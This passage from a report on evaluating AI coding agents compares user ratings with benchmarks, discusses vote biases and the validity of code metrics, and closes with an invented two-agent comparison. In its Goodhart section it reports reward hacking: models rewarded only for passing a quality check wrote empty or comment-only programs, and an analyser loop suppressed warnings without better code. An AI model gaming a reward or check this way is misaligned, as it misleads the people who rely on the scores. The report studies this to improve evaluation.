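Chen and colleagues then compared the ratings with seven benchmarks for similar work. Positive numbers favour GPT-5 over Claude Sonnet 4.

| Type of task | Difference in ratings | Difference on the benchmark |
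|---|---|---|
| Testing code | +4.0% | +21.8% |
| Fixing automatic builds and tests | +24.1% | +28.9% |
| Fixing issues in a codebase | +7.5% | +1.8% |
| Fixing vaguely described issues | −6.1% | +15.8% |
| Research | −7.8% | +14.6% |
| Administrative tasks | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Writing code from scratch | −17.9% | +19.0% |

GPT-5 won on six benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 for four of the seven types of task, which is a good reason not to choose a model by benchmark alone. The reported correlation is much weaker evidence. The paper gives it as −0.11 in the text and −0.18 in the table, but recalculating it from the seven pairs of numbers gives +0.30. Without the row on automatic builds, it is −0.35. Some types of task had as few as 35 ratings, so several of the smaller differences could be due to chance. For the two Claude models, the reported correlation was 0.66.

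Session features can suggest why users prefer one model, but they can be read in more than one way. Users sent 32% fewer messages with GPT-5, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that users gave up sooner. SWE-Together, by contrast, counted fewer corrections in an agent's favour. GPT-5 also ran at high reasoning effort, so longer waits may partly explain its lower ratings.

### Keep Rate and CursorBench

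Companies that sell coding agents have far more data of this kind than researchers do. Cursor measures Keep Rate, which *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) defines as the share of an agent's proposed changes that are still in the user's codebase after fixed periods of time. Keep Rate can catch code that a developer commits and then has to repair, which a rate measured at the commit would miss. Cursor also uses a language model to assess users' replies, counting a move to the next feature as a good sign and a pasted error message as a bad one.

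Cursor uses both measures to compare versions of its agent on live users. In one test, a more expensive model for summarising conversations made a negligible difference to quality, so the company did not adopt it. Heule and Katz don't report Keep Rate values or the length of the periods, so outsiders can't compare Keep Rate with the rates in SWE-chat.

Cursor also has an offline benchmark, CursorBench, made from its own engineers' sessions. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a median of 181 changed lines per task, compared with 7 to 10 for two versions of SWE-bench. The task descriptions are shorter, with a median of 390 characters compared with 1,185 to 3,055. In one task, a developer reports that a job ends with an error even though a retry succeeded. The agent has to trace the problem to a bug in a build tool, despite unrelated warnings in the logs that suggest other causes.

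In a March 2026 post called "How we compare model quality in Cursor", Cursor described how it combines the two kinds of evidence to keep its view of model quality in line with what developers actually do. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), Cursor plots CursorBench scores against an online measure and argues that the scores match developers' experience better than public benchmarks do. The critique objects that nobody outside the company can verify this, and that CursorBench measures a model inside Cursor's own agent software, which is useful to Cursor's customers but doesn't isolate the model's ability.

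Cursor chooses the tasks, the online measures and the results it publishes. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story, calls Cursor an "unusually neutral judge" because it supports every major model. But Cursor also sells its own Composer models, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* points out that Cursor has an incentive to make them look cheap in the cost comparisons it publishes.

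Scores from different versions aren't comparable either. Composer 2 scored 61.3% in March, and Cursor's leaderboard for CursorBench 4.1 lists the same score for Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting, but Cursor added long tasks and changed others between the two results. Although Cursor says it also evaluates code quality and interactive behaviour, Epoch AI describes the public score as a measure of correctness, so it can't show which agent is more pleasant to work with.

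### Turning votes into rankings

On voting platforms, users choose between two models' answers. Copilot Arena shows two completions inside a code editor, and accepting one counts as a vote. BigCodeArena runs both programs so users can try them before voting.

A common way to turn votes into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength $R$. On the usual scale, the chance that A beats B is

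$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

The platform chooses the strength scores that best fit all the votes, so it can rank two models that were never compared directly, as long as both were compared with some of the same other models. A model that wins 60% of its votes against another is about 70 points stronger.

Small habits can produce a gap of that size. Suppose two models are equally good, but one in five users always picks the upper answer. A model that always appears on top will win 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of the votes. Random placement removes this advantage but makes real differences look smaller. If the other four in five users prefer a model 75% of the time, it will win only 70% of all votes.

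Randomizing the position of the two completions doesn't correct for differences in speed, because the faster model's completion still appears sooner. Copilot Arena therefore waits until both are ready before showing either. This makes the votes a fairer measure of content, but they no longer reflect speed, which developers care about in daily work.

Running the programs helps voters notice broken code, but it can also draw their attention to appearance. Voters may prefer a web page with attractive colours to a plainer one whose code is much easier to maintain, especially if they never look at the code.

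Longer answers may win because they look more thorough. A platform can estimate this effect by adding the difference in length to the model, then compare strengths as if both answers were equally long. But this can overcorrect when the extra length helps make an answer better, for example because it handles returned DVDs and the other answer doesn't.

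## Checking that a proxy tracks the quality it stands for

Every proxy rests on an assumption about what makes an answer good, as the length correction for votes does. Evaluators test this assumption by checking the proxy's construct validity, which is how well it captures the quality it stands for. They can't observe validity directly, so they collect several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Question | Coding example |
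|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look like a plausible sign of the quality? | Unexplained numbers plausibly make code harder to read, whereas the author's number of commits has no obvious connection to readability. |
| Content | Does it cover all parts of the quality? | The Maintainability Index counts length and complexity but ignores whether a component is reusable. |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the same quality? | A model judge's readability scores should rise with developers' ratings. |
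| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other qualities? | A complexity score that simply follows the line count measures size. |
| Predictive | Does it predict what it should? | Code with a better maintainability score should take less work to change. |

Face validity is the easiest evidence to get and the weakest. In CodeThread's regression, no static score predicted which version was harder to extend, even though nesting and length seem like signs of code that is hard to change.

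A measure can also lose content when people simplify it. According to *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (2024), the original Maintainability Index of 1992 included the share of comments, but Microsoft left this out of the version it added to Visual Studio in 2011.

A proxy that agrees with other measures of a quality in one programming language may not do so in another. Kadam cites a benchmark on which language models' readability scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research software metrics, finds that quality metrics transfer poorly across languages and domains. For example, a lack of unit tests is a fault in a shared library but not in a notebook that a scientist will use once.

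### What common Java metrics measure

In *Assessing the Construct Validity of Object-Oriented, Class-Level Code Quality Metrics*, Arif, Kuutila and Ralph (2026) tested convergent and discriminant validity together. They computed 63 metrics for the classes in Apache Maven, a Java build tool. Each metric was supposed to reflect size, cohesion (how well the parts of a class belong together), coupling (how much classes depend on each other) or inheritance (how classes extend other classes).

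The researchers then used factor analysis to find groups of metrics that rise and fall together, and treated each group as evidence of one underlying quality. They checked the groups on 22 other projects. Of the 63 metrics, 24 belonged with the quality they were supposed to measure, 10 belonged with a different one and 10 with none. The results for the other 19 were inconclusive.

Eleven of the 24 successful metrics measure size, so the tools are better at measuring how big a class is than how well it is designed. LCOM2, a well-known cohesion metric, also turned out to belong with the size metrics. A team that used LCOM2 to compare two agents might learn only which one writes bigger classes.

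Different tools can report different values for the same metric. Three tools calculate the depth of a class's inheritance tree, but one tool's values correlated with those of the other two at only 0.27 and 0.33. Evaluators should therefore report the tool and its version along with the metric.

The study covers only Java classes and leaves out metrics for single functions, such as cyclomatic complexity. It also gives no direct evidence about later maintenance. A metric can measure size perfectly even if size doesn't affect how hard the code is to change later.

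### When measures agree for the wrong reason

Two measures can agree because they share a method. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models' rankings on 56 general AI benchmarks. Benchmarks for different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as strongly as benchmarks for the same ability. In some cases, benchmarks with the same design, such as the same score format, agreed more than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing.

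An evaluator can check whether a method distinguishes between two qualities of code by measuring both qualities with a second method as well. Suppose a model judge and a group of developers both rate readability and design. If the judge's readability scores correlate at 0.8 with its own design scores but at only 0.4 with the developers' readability ratings, the judge is probably basing both scores on one overall impression.

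The choice of models can also inflate agreement. Across thirteen models, Kadam found that the pass rate on DeepSWE correlated at 0.91 with FrontierCode scores and at −0.97 with erosion on SlopCodeBench. Because DeepSWE measures only correctness, these correlations raise doubts about whether the quality measures capture something distinct from correctness (discriminant validity).

Ten of the models passed between 55% and 77% of DeepSWE's tasks, and the other three passed between 10% and 18%. A measure that only separated these two groups would correlate with DeepSWE at about 0.96. The correlations are therefore little help in choosing between two strong models.

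### Broad claims based on one or two metrics

Berndt and colleagues checked whether nine coding benchmarks from the launch reports of frontier models state what they are meant to measure. Only DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual do so explicitly. For six others, the researchers had to infer the target from the tasks, and for SWE-Bench Pro they inferred "software development capability". The ninth, FrontierSWE, had too little published information for this part of the analysis.

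Six of the eight benchmarks analysed report a single main metric, and the other two, FrontierCode and SWE Atlas, report two. Using so few metrics is mainly a problem of content validity. Software engineers also work out requirements, design systems and review other people's code, and a pass rate on finished patches doesn't measure how well an agent does these things. The pass rate may be a good measure of the narrower skill of resolving issues, so the only fault may be in the claim that it measures software engineering ability in general.

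The benchmarks also leave out information that would help readers interpret a score. Of the seven with accessible task data, only four explicitly report each task's programming language, and only two report its difficulty. Without these labels, readers can't easily tell whether a model leads on all kinds of tasks or only on some, such as easy Python tasks.

Berndt and colleagues say these are potential threats and do not prove that any benchmark is invalid. They did not systematically check whether the benchmarks' makers had validated the scores.

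The problem extends beyond coding. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. It found that 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity, and pointing out that the tasks were realistic was enough to count. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### What happens when a proxy becomes a target

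A proxy that works on ordinary code can fail once people start optimising for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. An analyser's warnings may be a fair guide to quality when nobody is trying to remove them, but an agent that sees the warnings can often silence them without making the code clearer.

Kadam reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving AI-written code. Of these, 526 measured correctness, but only 70 measured any quality besides the one the technique was meant to improve. The others can't show whether, for instance, a technique that removed security warnings also made the code harder to read.

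Many studies also give the new technique more computing power than the baseline. A technique may call the model four times to write, criticise and revise a program, while the baseline gets one call. A fairer baseline is best-of-n sampling, in which the evaluator asks the model for *n* separate solutions, discards those that fail the tests in the task description, and keeps the one that does best on some signal, such as fewest warnings.

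Picking the best of several solutions can produce large gains without the model getting any better at writing code. If half of a model's solutions have at most two warnings, the best of four will have at most two in 1 − 0.5⁴ = 94% of cases. A technique that uses four calls is worth its extra complexity only if it beats this baseline.

Kadam made this comparison with Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Gemma 4. One technique was an analyser loop, in which the model revises its code to fix problems that static analysis tools report. The loop keeps a revision only if it has fewer reported problems and still passes the public tests. The table compares the loop with best-of-4 at the same number of calls.

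| Measure | Analyser loop compared with best-of-4 |
|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | 7.5 to 10.5 fewer, on all four models |
| Cognitive complexity | clearly better on one model, clearly worse on another |
| Model judge's score, from 1 to 5 | 0.17 to 0.54 lower, on all four models |
| Human rating, from 1 to 5 | 0.14 lower on average, which could be chance (±0.26) |

The loop's only clear advantage was in issue counts, which come partly from the same tools that guided it. The human ratings don't confirm that its code was worse, but they give no sign that removing all those issues made it better.

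The issue count was initially a reasonable proxy. Across 440 programs, it had a correlation of −0.81 with Kadam's own quality ratings. It stopped being a good guide to improvement when a technique targeted it directly.

The conclusion also depends on the baseline. The judge scored the loop's code higher than code from a single call on three of the four models, so a study without the best-of-4 baseline could have reported that the loop improved quality even by an independent measure.

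The loop may also reduce correctness. On HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems, the larger Gemma model's pass rate was 9.94 points lower with the loop than with a single call, and two other models' pass rates were also lower. The pass rate of the weakest model, gpt-oss-120b, was 3.6 points higher.

HumanEval+ is an old benchmark that models have probably seen in training, and the strongest models had little room to improve on it. On programming contests held after the models' training, the loop had no detectable effect, although the test could have missed losses of up to about six points. But Claude Opus 5.5 also lost 8.9 points on DeepSWE, so the use of an old benchmark may not explain the whole loss.

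Kadam compared 66 published techniques on the larger Gemma model. Of these, 51 improved their target measures over a single call. One technique beat best-of-n on its main target by more than the 95% interval, 22 did worse, and 43 showed no clear difference. Chance alone would produce about two wins in 66 comparisons, so the single win is not convincing.

Some of the 22 losses may be unfair, because best-of-n used about four calls per task while many prompting and training techniques used one or two. Kadam also compared each group of techniques with best-of-n using roughly the same number of calls. The number of techniques that beat best-of-n on every target measure, ignoring the intervals, rose only from 16 to 19. However, the comparison used one mid-sized model, and it matched calls rather than tokens, so techniques with long calls could still use more computing power.

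### Training on a single signal

Models can exploit a proxy more thoroughly when it is their training reward. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of the outputs that earn a reward. When they rewarded code only for having no detected problems, a model learned to write empty programs or programs containing only comments.

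They then trained models of different sizes with different rewards. In the maintainability tests, a program counted as good quality if a Python type checker found no problems in it.

| Reward | Smallest model: passes tests | Smallest model: passes quality check | Largest model: passes tests | Largest model: passes quality check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 19.7% | 21.8% | 59.0% | 15.8% |
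| Tests only | 25.1% | 17.3% | 66.7% | 15.0% |
| Quality only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 56.5% | 94.4% |
| Both | 30.6% | 95.6% | 66.7% | 92.3% |

When trained on the quality reward alone, the smallest model wrote code that the type checker rated almost perfect but that was almost useless. The largest model (7 billion parameters) didn't do this, so a quality-only reward doesn't always lead to trivial code. The combined reward worked well at both sizes, but the same checker supplied the reward and the final score, so an independent measure might show a smaller gain.

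Tests are a proxy too, and training a model only to pass them can worsen qualities they don't measure. On database tasks, training the largest model this way raised its pass rate from 65% to 87%. But the researchers' detector found no risk of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, in only 6% of its programs, down from 88% before the training.

Empty code scores well on any measure that only counts faults. Kadam cites a case in which effectively empty output got a Maintainability Index of 100% and had no code smells. An evaluator can prevent this by giving credit for quality only to programs that pass the tests.

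A clean report from a static analyser isn't proof of a good fix. In *Frustrated with Code Quality Issues?* (2023), a language model revised files to fix problems reported by the analyser CodeQL, and human reviewers rejected 55% of the 2,397 revisions that CodeQL passed. That rate is high enough to support the point even though each revision had only one reviewer and the study had no baseline of reference patches.

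### How to choose and report measures

1. Name the decision. "Which agent should maintain our payment service?" is specific enough to guide the choice of measures, while "Which agent writes better code?" is not.
2. Pick the outcome that matters for that decision, such as whether maintainers merge the patch or how long the next change takes. Measure it directly on at least a small sample, so there is something to check the proxies against.
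3. Choose at least two proxies with different weaknesses. A linter misses poor design and a model judge may be swayed by flattering comments, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same patch.
4. Keep at least one measure out of optimisation. Nobody should use it to write prompts, train the model or select solutions. If the agent runs a linter before submitting its patch, that linter's warnings don't count as an independent measure.
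5. Report correctness beside quality, and give the quality scores both for all patches and for those that pass the tests.
6. Give an interval for each difference. If two agents are equally good and an evaluator compares them on four independent measures, there is a 19% chance that at least one 95% interval will wrongly exclude zero.
7. Repeat the validity check when the models, languages or type of task change. New models may make mistakes that the old proxies don't detect.

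Combining proxies into one score can reduce error, but only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each proxy is the true quality plus an error, and the error has $v$ times the variance of the quality. If the errors of two proxies correlate at $\rho$, the correlation between their average and the true quality is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + v(1+\rho)/2}}.$$

With $v = 3$, each proxy alone correlates with the quality at 0.50. Averaging two proxies whose errors are uncorrelated raises the correlation to 0.63, but if their errors correlate at 0.9, it rises only to 0.51. Two static scores that both depend heavily on code size are therefore not much better than one.

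An average also assumes that both proxies measure the same quality. If one measures readability and the other measures how easily an agent can change the code, the weights determine how much each quality counts. The people who will use the results should make that decision, and they need to see the separate scores to do so.

### An invented comparison of two agents

Suppose a company compares agents A and B on 200 tasks (all numbers here are invented). Each agent passes the tests on 140 tasks, 120 of which both agents pass. The company compares quality only on those 120, so neither agent benefits from having passed easier tasks.

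The rubric covers scope, design and project conventions but not correctness. For the last measure, a third agent makes the same follow-up change to each agent's code.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | A minus B (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that pass the tests | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0 points (−6 to +6) |
| New analyser warnings per patch | 1.1 | 2.0 | −0.9 (−1.3 to −0.5) |
| Patches that meet the rubric | 55.0% | 68.3% | −13 points (−24 to −3) |
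| Later changes that succeed | 74.2% | 60.8% | +13 points (+3 to +23) |

Agent A has fewer warnings and its code is easier for the third agent to extend, while agent B scores higher on the rubric. Averaging the three percentages gives both agents 66.4%, which hides these differences. If the company counts the rubric twice, B leads by about three points, and if it counts later changes twice, A leads by the same margin.

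The choice should depend on what the company wants the agent for.

| Intended use | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Patches for outside open-source projects | B | The rubric is closest to what maintainers decide. |
| Internal code that agents will extend | A | The later changes measure this outcome directly. |
| Code that people will maintain | not settled | No person has tried to change the code. |
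| A project that limits analyser warnings | A | The warning count is itself the requirement. |
| Scripts that nobody will reuse | the cheaper agent | The tests show no clear difference, and later changes don't matter. |
| A public claim that one agent writes better code | neither | The answer depends on the measure. |

Before choosing, the company should find out why the measures disagree. If A ran the same analyser while it worked, its low warning count shows only that it responded to the analyser's warnings. A low count would still help in a project that limits warnings, but it would not be independent evidence of better code.

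The company should also read the patches where only B met the rubric. Suppose A usually failed because it wrote its own version of a function the project already had. One later change may not reveal the problem with this duplication, because the third agent can edit just the new copy. A second change that affects both copies could reverse A's lead, so the company should try such a change before letting A work on code it expects to keep for years.
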